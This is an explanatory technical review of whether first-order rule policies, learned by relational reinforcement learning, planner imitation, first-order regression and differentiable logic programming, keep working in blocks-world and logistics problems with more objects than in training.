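# Do first-order rule policies generalise to different numbers of objects?

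## What is a first-order rule policy, and what must stay true when the number of objects changes?

A first-order rule policy chooses actions using if-then rules that name no particular object. "Move any clear block to the floor" is such a rule, and it applies unchanged to three blocks or three hundred. Since the late 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to make machines learn such rules, largely because learning takes little computation on small problems and the rules might then work on large ones. *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2013) gives the typical example of a learner that can use patterns from the best solutions to five-block problems in problems with 50 blocks. Size generalisation means performing well, without retraining, on problems with a different number of objects from those in training. Whether rule policies achieve it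 depends a good deal on how success is defined.

### The blocks world

Much of the evidence comes from a single toy problem, the blocks world. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) defines its best-known version, which has a finite number of cubes and a table large enough to hold them all. Each block sits on exactly one thing, either another block or the table, and carries at most one block. A block with nothing on it is clear. The only action is to move one clear block to the table or onto another clear block. A problem consists of a starting arrangement and a goal, such as having block a on block b. Papers on learning usually write "floor" instead of "table".

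Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World* that nobody needs a machine that rearranges blocks, though the planning literature has used the example far more than any other since the 1960s. They defend it on the grounds that an artificial domain gives clean problems, on which researchers can prove theorems and run systematic experiments. The blocks world suits the question of object counts particularly well because an experimenter can add a block without changing the laws of the world. Driessens and colleagues, in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning through Goal- and Policy Parametrization*, call it a standard testbed for relational reinforcement learning and use a version with a varying number of blocks.

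### Facts, rules and policies

A rule policy takes a list of facts as its input. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra and De Raedt, 2023) represents a tower with c on b, b on a and a on the floor as top(c), on(c,b), on(b,a) and on(a,floor). Here top and on are predicates, which are names of properties or relations. A predicate with its arguments is an atom. Lower-case arguments stand for particular objects and capitals for variables, so on(X,Y) is also an atom, but it doesn't refer to particular blocks. A fact is a true atom about particular objects, such as on(c,b). The input also includes two facts that stay the same for the whole attempt, isFloor(floor) and the goal, goal_on(a,b).

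*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) explains that its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language without negation. The rules therefore can't define top as "nothing lies on X", and the designer has to supply it as a separate predicate.

A first-order rule is an if-then statement whose conditions and action contain variables. Hazra and De Raedt's system, a neural network that learned by trial and error with three blocks, produced two rules for putting one block on another:

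- Unstacking rule: move(X,Y) if top(X), on(X,Z), isFloor(Y)
- Goal rule: move(X,Y) if top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X,Y)

The unstacking rule moves a clear block to the floor. The goal rule moves a block onto the block specified by the goal, provided that both are clear. Logic programmers often call a rule a "clause", and they call its conclusion the "head" and its conditions the "body", as Cropper and Dumančić (2020) do in *Inductive logic programming at 30*.

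A program applies a rule by replacing the rule's variables with particular objects, which is called grounding. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, call the result a ground rule. Replacing X with c, Z with b and Y with floor turns the unstacking rule into "move(c,floor) if top(c), on(c,b), isFloor(floor)". All three conditions are among the facts about the tower, so the rule allows the move. The reverse step, replacing particular objects with variables, is called lifting.

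A policy is a function that chooses an action in each state, for example "move c to the floor if c is clear, otherwise do nothing". Two rules alone do not make a policy, since both may apply at once, or one may apply to several blocks, so a rule policy also includes a way to choose. Fern, Yoon and Givan (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, arrange the rules in order, as a decision list. The policy follows the highest rule that allows any action. If that rule allows several, the policy takes the one that comes first in a fixed ordering of action and object names. If no rule allows anything, it takes the first legal action in that ordering. A choice of this sort can determine whether the policy takes two moves or nine.

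Learning also needs a measure of how well a policy does, which usually comes from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the next state or the probability of each possible next state, and a numerical reward for each step. In a relational MDP, a state is a set of facts, and an action applies an action type to objects, as in move(c,floor). *First Order Decision Diagrams for Relational MDPs* (2011) gives an example of why variables are useful. Without them, the goal of having some box in Paris has to be written as "box 1 in Paris, or box 2 in Paris" and so on for every box, and rewritten whenever a box is added.

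The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. Jiang and Luo give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.02 for each step, so a solution in three steps earns 0.94.

This report is about learned rules, although people can also write rules by hand. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. For example, given that move(c,floor) is right in the three-block tower and that move(a,floor) and move(c,a) are wrong, an ILP system can learn the rule "move(X,Y) if top(X), isFloor(Y)". Relational reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning that describes states, actions and policies in terms of objects and relations. The learner tries moves that nobody has labelled right or wrong, and adjusts its policy to the rewards, such as the 1 it receives when a lands on b. *Relational Reinforcement Learning*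 (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) applied this approach to blocks worlds in which the learner did not know beforehand what its actions would do.

### Why a fixed-length input sets a maximum

Jiang and Luo compared their rules with an ordinary feed-forward network. That network took each arrangement of blocks as a 7 × 7 × 7 array, with a 1 at entry (x, y, i) if block i stood at position (x, y). Seven was the largest number of blocks in their tests. The array has 343 entries, and the network's first layer has weights only for those. An eighth block would require an 8 × 8 × 8 array with 512 entries, so someone would have to build a larger network and train it again.

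The network also has trouble below the maximum number of blocks. It trained with four blocks, so the 147 input entries for the other three were always zero. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so training never changed the weights for those entries. When a fifth block appears, the network processes part of the arrangement with weights that still have their random starting values. A network with one output for each action has a similar limit, because the number of possible move atoms grows from 25 with four blocks and a floor to 64 with seven blocks and a floor.

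A rule has no slot for each object, so it stays the same when the number of objects changes. Hazra and De Raedt's rules draw their conditions from four predicates (top, isFloor, on and goal_on) and three variables, which makes 3 + 3 + 9 + 9 = 24 candidate atoms at any number of blocks. The number of atoms about particular objects does grow, from 40 with three blocks and a floor to 264 with ten blocks and a floor. Grounding also takes more computing time, because there are 24 ways to fill the three variables of the unstacking rule with distinct objects in the three-block world and 990 in the ten-block world.

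Like first-order rules, graph neural networks (GNNs) accept any number of objects, because they pass messages between objects using the same weights for every object. The restriction to a fixed number of objects therefore comes from fixed-length inputs, not from neural networks in general.

### What "still valid" can mean

When a rule policy is given more blocks than it was trained on, the claim that its rules are still valid can mean three things. The weakest is that the rules still apply, meaning that in each state the program can ground them and at least one allows a legal action. A stronger claim is that following the rules leads to the goal, and the strongest is that it does so in close to the fewest possible moves. On a ten-block problem, a policy can satisfy a weaker claim and fail a stronger one.

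The ten blocks stand in two towers of five. Block a is on top of one tower. In the other tower, block b is second from the top, with block t above it. The goal is to have a on b, which can be reached in two moves by putting t on the floor and then a on b.

At least one of Hazra and De Raedt's rules applies in this state and in every later state until the goal is reached. As long as any block sits on another, the unstacking rule allows a move. Once all ten blocks are on the floor, a and b are both clear, so the goal rule allows a move. The rules also reach the goal, because each unstacking move puts one more block on the floor, and after at most eight such moves only the goal rule is left.

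The number of moves depends on which rule has preference when both apply. If the unstacking rule does, the policy puts all eight blocks that sit on other blocks, including a, on the floor before it applies the goal rule, for a total of nine moves. If the goal rule does, the policy moves a onto b as soon as b is clear. This takes two moves if the policy happens to pick t first. But the unstacking rule doesn't distinguish t from the blocks in the other tower, so the policy may put a and the three blocks beneath it on the floor before it moves t, and then it needs six moves.

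The same arithmetic works for two equal towers of any height:

| | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | n blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal rule has preference | 2 to 6 | 2 to 51 | 2 to n/2 + 1 |
| Unstacking rule has preference | 9 | 99 | n − 1 |

The worst case is not typical. If the goal rule has preference and the policy chooses which tower to unstack by a fair coin toss, it needs 2.94 moves on average with ten blocks, and the average stays below three however tall the towers are. Adding towers would raise the average more than making them taller, because the policy would be less likely to pick the right one.

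With ten blocks, the returns differ only slightly, from 0.96 for two moves to 0.88 for six and 0.82 for nine. With a hundred blocks, the extra moves can make a policy fail. Jiang and Luo end any attempt that has not reached the goal within 50 steps, so a policy that needs 99 moves counts as a failure even though its rules would eventually reach the goal. A low score on a large problem can therefore mean that the rules never reach the goal, or only that they take too many steps.

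The wasted moves come from a missing condition. For a goal of this kind, the shortest solution takes one move for every block above a or b, plus one to put a on b. A rule that unstacked only those blocks would never waste a move, however many blocks there were. But it would need the relation "above", which can hold between blocks any distance apart, while the predicate "on" covers only direct neighbours. Fern and colleagues' rule language handles this with an asterisk, which turns a relation into a chain of any length. Their example policy for clearing the red blocks picks up a clear block only if it is somewhere above a red one.

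We can't expect any such repair to work for every goal. Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard when the goal may be any arrangement of the blocks. No known method solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. But grounding a fixed set of rules like these takes only polynomial time, so if a rule policy always found a shortest plan, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

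Finding a reasonably short plan is easy compared with finding the shortest one. Gupta and Nau point out that moving every block to the table and rebuilding the towers from the bottom takes at most 2m moves for m blocks. Slaney and Thiébaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* analyses several simple methods whose running time is proportional to the number of blocks. These methods produce plans at most twice as long as the shortest, and the average in the paper's experiments was well below that. For general goals, it is fairer to require a rule policy to stay within some such factor of the shortest length than to require the shortest plan.

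### Distinct variables, distinct objects

All these counts depend on the convention that Z and Y in the unstacking rule must be different objects. The condition on(X,Z) is meant to exclude blocks that are already on the floor, and it fails to do so without this convention. If a clear block d is on the floor, the facts include top(d), on(d,floor) and isFloor(floor), so every condition holds when Z and Y are both floor. The rule then allows move(d,floor), which changes nothing, and the policy can repeat that move for ever. If the unstacking rule has preference, the policy never applies the goal rule, even with all ten blocks on the floor.

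Hazra and De Raedt rule this out with the Object Identity assumption, which requires different variables to stand for different objects. If Y is the floor, Z cannot be, so X must be on a block. Ordinary logic programming does not include this assumption, so anyone who copies the two rules into another program must also copy the assumption or add the condition that Z differs from Y.

Something must also stop the policy when it reaches the goal. Once a sits on b, a is a clear block on top of another block, so the unstacking rule would take it off again. Fern and colleagues avoid this problem in their set-up by making goal states terminal, so the policy takes no further actions.

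### What else may change along with the count

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. A change in the number of objects is one kind, and it often comes with others. An experiment that changes several things at once cannot show which of them caused a failure.

Changing the number of blocks also changes their arrangement, but researchers can test new arrangements without changing the number. Jiang and Luo rearranged the four training blocks by swapping two of them or splitting them into two columns, and ran other tests with five, six and seven blocks. Hazra and De Raedt also report separate results for unseen arrangements, more blocks, more stacks and an unseen goal.

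The goal can change even when the number of blocks stays the same. Džeroski and colleagues used three goals: stack everything into one tower, put everything on the ground, or put a on b. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2020), in *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks*, allow any arrangement as a goal and call those three trivial by comparison. A policy can follow a new goal only if the goal is part of its input. Hazra and De Raedt include it as the fact goal_on(a,b), and replacing that with goal_on(c,d) makes the same two rules put c on d. A rule with a and b written into it would have to be learned again.

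New kinds of object can change what a predicate implies. Gupta and Nau note that Winograd's original blocks world also had pyramids and blocks of different sizes. Nothing can be put on a pyramid, even a clear one, so top(Y) would no longer guarantee that a block can go onto Y.

Finally, the dynamics may differ, meaning what actions do and when they are possible. Gupta and Nau consider tables that hold only a limited number of blocks. If the blocks also differ in size, some problems have only solutions of at least exponential length. A much milder limit can make the two rules fail. Suppose the floor in the ten-block problem has room for three stacks, and the policy begins by moving a to the floor. The floor is now full, and the unstacking rule keeps selecting impossible moves. The problem could still be solved by moving t onto a's old tower and then a onto b, but neither rule allows the move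 of t. Training with three blocks would never have revealed this failure, because three blocks can form at most three stacks, which fit on the floor.

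## How did the first relational learners get policies from small problems?

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in almost 59 million. A program can work out the best move for every arrangement of three blocks, but not for every arrangement of ten. The first relational learners therefore took their examples from small problems and looked for a pattern that would carry over to large ones. The main choice was whether the pattern should describe how much each action is worth or just which action to take.

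### Learning values, then actions

Džeroski, De Raedt and Blockeel introduced relational reinforcement learning in 1998, and Džeroski and De Raedt developed it further with Driessens in 2001. They started from Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The Q-value of an action is the return the learner can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. In a world without chance, it can update an entry after each move by setting

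Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once the table is accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

A table of Q-values has no entry for a state the learner has never visited, so it doesn't help once someone adds a block. Džeroski and colleagues replaced the table with a first-order regression tree. A regression tree predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to a leaf containing the prediction. In a first-order tree the tests contain variables, for example "is X on another block?", so the same tree gives a prediction for any number of blocks. The learner fits the tree to the states, actions and Q-values from its attempts so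 far.

But the prediction may be wrong. Suppose the goal is to put every block on the floor, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. If k blocks are not yet on the floor, the best action has a Q-value of 0.9 to the power k − 1. That is 0.9 for a tower of three blocks and 0.43 for a tower of ten, although the best action in both cases is to move the top block to the floor.

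A tree can match every Q-value in the three-block world exactly and still give a bad policy for ten blocks. This one does:

- X moves from a block to the floor, and the block under X stands on the floor: 1
- X moves from a block to the floor, and the block under X stands on another block: 0.9
- X moves from one block to another: 0.9
- X moves from the floor onto a block: 0.81

With three blocks, the second and third cases never arise in the same state, so their shared value does no harm. Both can arise in the same state when there are two towers of five. Moving a top block to the floor is then worth 0.48 and moving it onto the other tower is worth 0.43, but the tree predicts 0.9 for both. If block a starts on block c, block b is on top of the other tower, and the policy breaks ties alphabetically, it will keep moving a onto b and back onto c forever.

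Adding a predicate that counts the stacked blocks would not solve this. Each leaf holds a fixed number, and the three-block examples never include a count above two. Taller towers would require more leaves and examples to fit those leaves.

Džeroski and colleagues' remedy was to learn a second tree from the first. For each state in its experience, the learner compares the Q-values of the available actions, labels those with the highest value as optimal and the rest as not optimal, and fits a tree to these labels. In the unstacking example, the tree only needs to test whether an action moves a block to the floor. This test identifies the optimal actions with either three or ten blocks, because the labels depend on how the Q-values rank, not on their size.

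An action tree learned in a small world can still be wrong for a larger one. If the goal is to put a on b and the goal rule is preferred, the two rules from Hazra and De Raedt's system never waste a move in a three-block world, but they can in a four-block world. If a is on d and c is on b, the shortest solution is to put c on the floor and then a on b, but the unstacking rule may put a on the floor first. No three-block example could have taught the learner to avoid this extra move.

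*Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* describes the 2001 experiments as showing some generalisation across worlds of 3 to 10 blocks, with a separate policy for each of three goals. Fern and colleagues wrote that researchers using value-based methods had by then tried regression trees, methods that compare new cases with stored ones, and graph kernels, which measure the similarity of graphs, and that none of these had generalised well over varying numbers of objects.

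Researchers continued to learn value functions, however. In *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains*, Das, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) replace the single tree with a sum of many, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They report that this performs about as well as other relational methods with fewer training attempts. They concede that the shape of the value function is almost always unknown without difficult feature engineering, which they give as a reason some researchers chose to learn policies directly.

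### Learning from a planner's solutions

Yoon, Fern and Givan did not use Q-values for large problems. Their *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (2002) gives an example of why. In a blocks world where the colours of blocks affect the actions, the goal is to clear block a. Repeatedly removing the clear block above a is a very simple and optimal policy, but the number of groups of states with different values grows exponentially with the number of steps the learner looks ahead.

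The method first generates small problems at random and solves them with PGraphplan, a planner that handles actions with uncertain results. The planner needs a full description of what each action does, and it becomes slow as objects are added because it grounds the whole problem. The slowdown doesn't matter much for problems of five or six blocks.

For each problem, the program uses a planner to find the best actions in the starting state, simulates one of them, and calls the planner again from the resulting state. It continues until it reaches the goal or a step limit. Every state along the way becomes a training example, together with all the actions that the planner labels as optimal there. The examples include intermediate states because a policy also has to act in them, and they may look quite different from starting states.

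The learner then looks for rules of the form "apply this action to any object in this class". One useful rule is to pick up any clear block that belongs on the table but isn't there yet. The learner describes classes by combining the problem's predicates in a small concept language, with operations such as "not", "and" and "related to something in class C". The language also uses an asterisk for chains of a relation, so it can express "above" without a separate definition.

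Each predicate has a goal version, such as goal_on for on. The learner combines the two into another predicate, con. con(a,b) means that a is on b both now and in the goal. By chaining con, the learner can describe the blocks in towers that are already correct down to the table, and then the blocks that should go on those towers next. These descriptions stay the same length however tall the towers are.

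The learner builds a decision list one rule at a time. It searches for a rule that agrees with the planner on the examples the rule covers and that covers as many examples as possible. It adds this rule to the list, sets aside the covered examples, and repeats the search on the rest. Each search starts from the class of all objects and narrows it by adding conditions, keeping only the five most promising descriptions at each stage. It can therefore find fairly complex rules but may miss simple ones.

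Yoon and colleagues tested the policies on six domains. In the blocks worlds, a quick way of stacking a block sometimes fails. In the paint worlds, the chance of stacking a block successfully depends on its colour, which the policy can try to change. The logistics problems involve delivering packages with cars and trucks. For these, the researchers trained on problems with 3 cities, 2 cars, 2 trucks and 3 packages, and tested on problems with 5 cities, 7 cars, 7 trucks and 20 packages. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved within a limit of 80 to 160 actions, averaged over 40 training runs with 1,000 test problems each.

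| Domain | Training | Test | One decision list | Nine lists voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 6 blocks | 20 blocks | 91% | 100% |
| Coloured blocks | 6 blocks | 20 blocks | 89% | 98% |
| Paint, colour of held block matters | 5 blocks | 20 blocks | 91% | 99% |
| Paint, colours of both blocks matter | 5 blocks | 20 blocks | 42% | 97% |
| Logistics | 3 packages | 20 packages | 93% | 96% |
| Logistics with rain | 3 packages | 20 packages | 85% | 96% |

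These are good results for a jump from 5 or 6 blocks to 20, especially since the goal was an arbitrary arrangement of blocks. A random policy solved none of the problems. The successful solutions were also reasonably short. Those of the voting policies took 3% to 8% more actions than those of handwritten policies. The handwritten policies solved every problem, though, and no learned policy did better on solution length.

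The single lists failed mostly because of rare bad choices. A list often ended with a catch-all rule such as "unstack anything", which the learner had added to cover a few leftover examples. On a large problem, the policy sometimes reached a state where no earlier rule applied. The catch-all rule then took a block off a correctly built tower, another rule put it back, and the policy repeated these two steps until time ran out.

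Rare mistakes matter more on larger problems because there are more chances to make them. The successful solutions to the 20-block problems in the first row took about 46 actions. If one choice in a hundred is fatal, a policy gets through ten actions about 90% of the time, but through 46 actions only 63% of the time. A policy can therefore look almost perfect on small problems and still fail often on large ones, even if its rules are just as accurate per choice.

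More training data helped up to a point. In the plain blocks world, going from 10 training problems to 200 raised the success rate of a single list from 67% to 91%. In the harder paint world, the rate was 43% with 50 problems, 50% with 100 and 42% with 200. Voting, rather than more data, improved the results there. The learner built nine lists from different random samples of the training data, and the policy took the action with the most votes. A bad catch-all rule in one list was usually missing from the others, so they outvoted it.

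Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a set of voting lists is difficult to analyse, by hand or by automated reasoning. The single lists are easier to read, but they failed more than half the time in the harder paint world.

The concept language also lacked some useful concepts. The researchers added two by hand to the logistics domains, "packages not currently at their goal" and "packages heading to the same city as a package in the selected vehicle". These raised a single list's rate from 93% to 99% without rain and from 85% to 94% with it. In the harder paint world, extra concepts raised the rate only from 42% to 58%, compared with 97% from voting.

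The paper also compares the method with an earlier learner by Martin and Geffner, which used a similar concept language. After training on 50 deterministic five-block problems, Martin and Geffner's policy solved 72% of 20-block problems. A single list from the newer learner solved 80%, and voting lists solved 98%. Yoon and colleagues could not tell whether the single list's gain came from the new search or the new language. They expected voting to help Martin and Geffner's learner in much the same way.

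### Deriving the conditions from the dynamics

A general-purpose concept language leaves the learner to search through many descriptions that have nothing to do with the problem. Gretton and Thiébaux (2012), in *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection*, a paper first presented in 2004, instead derive the candidate conditions from the goal and the known effects of actions. Their tool is first-order regression. Given a condition and an action, regression works out what must be true before the action for the condition to be true after it. (Regression in this sense has nothing to do with regression trees. Related methods regress a goal through the steps of an example plan.)

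Take a logistics problem with a reward for having at least one box in Sydney. Regressing this goal through the action "unload" gives the condition that some box is on a truck in Sydney. Regressing that through "drive" gives the condition that some box is on a truck in another city. Two more steps, through "load" and "drive" again, cover a box that is still waiting for a truck. The learner then uses about a hundred examples of optimal actions and their values to pick out the conditions it needs. It produced this policy in a matter of seconds:

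| Condition | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Some box is in Sydney | None | 2000 |
| Some box is on a truck in Sydney | Unload the box | 1900 |
| Some box is on a truck in another city | Drive the truck to Sydney | 1805 |
| Some box and some truck are in the same city, not Sydney | Load the box | 1714.75 |
| Some box is in a city and some truck is elsewhere | Drive the truck to the box's city | 1629.01 |

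The policy uses the first row whose condition holds. Each value is 0.95 times the one above it, because each row is one step further from the goal. No row refers to the number of boxes, trucks or cities, and the goal is never more than four steps away, however many there are. The policy is therefore optimal for any number of objects, which neither of the earlier methods could guarantee.

Gretton and Thiébaux got a similar result in the blocks world, where the goal was to have at least three blocks on the table. From thirteen examples, one for each arrangement of three blocks, their method learned a policy in 0.2 seconds that is optimal with any number of blocks. The method also worked when moves sometimes failed.

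This approach fails when the goal requires "all" instead of "at least three". If every block must be in its place, more blocks can mean more steps and therefore new values. The learner splits its examples until those in each leaf share the same action and value, so each distance from the goal needs its own leaf. Gretton and Thiébaux paraphrase the resulting policy as follows: if the goal is eight moves away, find a move that brings it to seven; if it is seven moves away, find a move that brings it to six; and so on. This policy has no rule for a goal nine moves away.

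This makes the policy depend on the planning horizons of its training examples, meaning the number of steps each example takes to reach the goal. An eight-move example can yield a policy that is optimal for every blocks-world problem within eight moves of its goal. That includes every five-block problem, and a hundred-block problem in which only a few blocks are out of place. But the policy fails on some six-block problems, because moving the bottom block of a six-block tower to the top, with the others in the same order, takes ten moves.

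Unstacking has the same difficulty, since "every block on the floor" is also an "all" goal. Trained on three blocks, Gretton and Thiébaux's learner would cover states up to two moves from the goal, whereas the action tree needs only its one question for any number of blocks. Their learner derives its conditions by sound reasoning about the dynamics, but each leaf must also predict the right value, so it has the same weakness as the value tree.

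Training on longer solutions could push the horizon further out, but the learning time grows quickly. The program can generate conditions fast, and in the blocks world it could regress a goal through 100 steps in under a minute. Checking which examples satisfy which conditions takes much longer. When trained on a single ten-block solution, the program took 132 seconds to learn a policy for the five highest values in the examples and 2,559 seconds for the six highest. For a logistics problem in which all packages had to reach Sydney, the researchers stopped one run after nearly five hours, when it had covered five of the twelve values. Another run, which discarded conditions that no example satisfied, covered nine values in 17 minutes.

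The learner also searches only for optimal policies, so it would never find the simple but wasteful strategy of putting every block on the table and rebuilding the towers.

### What people supplied by hand

All of these learners needed help from people, though in different places:

| Method | Predicates and concepts | Knowledge of what actions do | Source of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Džeroski and colleagues | Basic predicates, plus definitions such as "above" | None | The learner's own attempts |
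| Yoon and colleagues | Basic predicates and their goal versions; a general concept language | Full model, for the planner | The planner's solutions to small problems |
| Gretton and Thiébaux | Basic predicates; the program derives the rest | Full model, for solving problems and deriving conditions | Optimal solutions to small problems |

The method of Džeroski and colleagues required the least knowledge of the world, but a person still had to supply the relation "above". This is a substantial hint, because "on" relates a block only to the one directly beneath it, while "above" also covers blocks further down. Supplying it therefore does part of the generalisation from small towers to tall ones.

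People also had to choose the order of the learner's problems. When the only reward is for reaching the goal, a learner that starts by moving blocks at random is unlikely to earn any reward on a large problem. According to Yoon and colleagues, Džeroski and colleagues therefore started with small problems and gradually increased their size.

Gretton and Thiébaux's method needs a full model, but they argue that describing the actions is not excessive work. Methods that calculate the whole value function by logical reasoning need the same description. In practice, those methods also need a list of facts that can never be true together, such as a box being in two places at once, and Gretton and Thiébaux found that this list took longer to write than the action descriptions. Even with a theorem prover to simplify the formulas, they could not get that approach to look more than three or four steps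 ahead in standard problems.

Fern and colleagues later removed the need for a planner and solved examples. Their program needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and gives a possible next state and reward. To improve a policy, the program tries each available action in the simulator, then follows the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and averages the returns over several runs. It then learns a new policy that imitates the actions with the best averages, and repeats the process.

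The program makes its own easy problems so that it can find some reward at the start. It takes a random state, carries out a few random actions, and uses some of the facts in the final state as the goal. As the policy improves, the program lengthens these random walks. An easy problem is one whose goal is only a few actions away, and it may have as many objects as a hard one. The program came second of three entrants in the hand-tailored track of the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, where people had written the other entries separately for each domain.

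## Do rules trained by gradient descent still work with more blocks, keys and obstacles?

The learners of the early 2000s found their rules by search, comparing one candidate rule with another. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts many numbers in small steps, each in the direction that improves the result. This works only if the result changes smoothly with the numbers. Adding a condition to a rule is not a smooth change, because the condition is either in the rule or not.

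Several research groups have made rules trainable by gradient descent by letting a rule be partly in force. Payani and Fekri (2020) give the main motive in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*. Older relational learners were hard to combine with networks that process images, because gradients cannot pass through a rule search. The approach also allows a fairly direct comparison between rules and ordinary networks, since the same procedure can train either.

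### How a rule can be partly in force

Jiang and Luo's Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL) adapts differentiable ILP, a method by Evans and Grefenstette, to reinforcement learning. NLRL lists every possible atom about the objects present and gives each a value between 0 and 1, representing confidence that the atom is true. In a tower with c on b and b on a, on(c,b) starts at 1 and on(b,c) at 0.

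A person then supplies templates for the candidate rules, and the program generates all the rules that fit them. Each template fixes how many arguments a predicate has, how many additional variables its rule may use, and whether the rule may refer to invented predicates. Beretta, Monica and Bergenti explain in *Capturing a Recursive Pattern in Neural-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* that each rule must have exactly two conditions. The unstacking rule has three, so the learner has to build it in stages from predicates it invents. Jiang and Luo allowed four invented predicates and used the same templates for them in every task, changing only the template for the action.

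The slides from Jiang and Luo's conference talk explain what the system learned for unstacking. One invented predicate picks out blocks that sit on other blocks, and another picks out those that are also clear. With readable names, such a program could look like this:

- high(X) if on(X,Y), on(Y,Z)
- movable(X) if high(X), top(X)
- move(X,Y) if movable(X), isFloor(Y)

At the start of training, each of these rules is one of many candidates for its place. Every candidate has a weight, and the weights for each place add up to 1. Training moves weight from bad candidates to good ones.

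To apply a candidate rule, the program multiplies the values of its two conditions. If several groundings lead to the same conclusion, it keeps the highest product. It then multiplies that product by the rule's weight and adds up the results for all candidates competing for the same slot. If a predicate has two rule slots, which give values p and q, the program combines them as p + q − pq, which never exceeds 1. It repeats this process a fixed number of times, and the conclusions of one step can serve as conditions in the next.

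Suppose each of the three rules above has a weight of 0.9, and ignore the other candidates. In the three-block tower, the first step gives high(c) a value of 0.9. The second gives movable(c) a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the third gives move(c,floor) a value of 0.729. The program can calculate how the value of the move depends on each weight. For example, raising the weight of the middle rule by 0.01 would raise the value of the move by 0.0081.

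These values determine the probabilities of the actions. If they add up to 1 or more, the program divides each by the total; if they add up to less, it shares the remainder equally among all actions. In the example, the remainder of 0.271 is split among 16 possible actions, so the policy moves c to the floor with a probability of 0.746. Jiang and Luo found this arrangement crucial for learning readable rules. If the program always divided by the total, a value of 0.1 would be as good as a value of 1 whenever the other actions had a value of 0, so training would not push the weights towards 1.

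The last component is policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method. The program attempts the task and compares the return that followed each action with the return predicted by a small separate network. It then adjusts the rule weights to make actions that led to higher returns than predicted more likely.

### From four blocks to seven

Jiang and Luo trained NLRL with four blocks on the three goals Džeroski and colleagues had used: every block on the floor (UNSTACK), all blocks in a single column (STACK), and block a on block b (ON). They compared NLRL with the feed-forward network whose input is a 7 × 7 × 7 array. For each task, training always began from the same arrangement. The table gives average returns over 500 attempts.

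| Task | Blocks | NLRL | Feed-forward network | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | 4 (training) | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | 5 | 0.915 | −0.980 | 0.920 |
| | 6 | 0.891 | −0.980 | 0.900 |
| | 7 | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| STACK | 4 (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | 5 | 0.891 | −0.980 | 0.920 |
| | 6 | 0.856 | −0.980 | 0.900 |
| | 7 | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| ON | 4 (training) | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
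| | 5 | 0.890 | −0.980 | 0.900 |
| | 6 | 0.865 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| | 7 | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

A return of −0.980 means the attempt ran out of time, which happened to the network on every attempt with more than four blocks. Each step reduces the return by 0.02, so NLRL's shortfall on UNSTACK equals 0.15 wasted moves per attempt with four blocks and 0.6 with seven. On STACK, it rises from 1.5 wasted moves to 2.6. Jiang and Luo attribute the small losses on UNSTACK to weights close to but not equal to 1, which allow some random moves. They used the first training run for NLRL and the best of five for the network, so the selection favoured the network.

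But the network failed even with four blocks when the top two blocks of the starting tower were swapped, with its return falling to −0.940 on UNSTACK and −0.980 on ON. It had apparently memorised one sequence of moves from one starting position, so its failures with five, six and seven blocks are weak evidence about the effect of adding blocks.

The STACK task starts with four blocks side by side on the floor, and the swap test switches the two on the right, c and d. The facts don't change, because both blocks are still clear and still on the floor. NLRL therefore received the same input as in training and got almost the same return (0.913 instead of 0.910). The network's array also recorded horizontal positions, so its input changed, and it failed every time. Giving the network the list of facts would have removed this difference without changing how it learned.

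### A fairer test for the network

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the block experiments with more varied training. They still used four blocks at a time, but drew them at random from the seven, so the network gained experience with every block that would appear in the tests. They also trained it with a newer algorithm, which may account for part of the change. Here are some of the returns, averaged over 1,000 attempts:

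| Test | Network, Jiang and Luo | Network, Ma and colleagues | NLRL, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK, top two swapped | −0.940 | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| UNSTACK, two columns of two | −0.852 | −0.951 | 0.956 |
| UNSTACK, 7 blocks | −0.980 | 0.762 | 0.855 |
| STACK, 5 blocks | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.863 |
| STACK, 7 blocks | −0.980 | −0.923 | 0.791 |
| ON, top two swapped | −0.980 | 0.840 | 0.915 |
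| ON, 5 blocks | −0.980 | −0.910 | 0.888 |
| ON, 7 blocks | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.839 |

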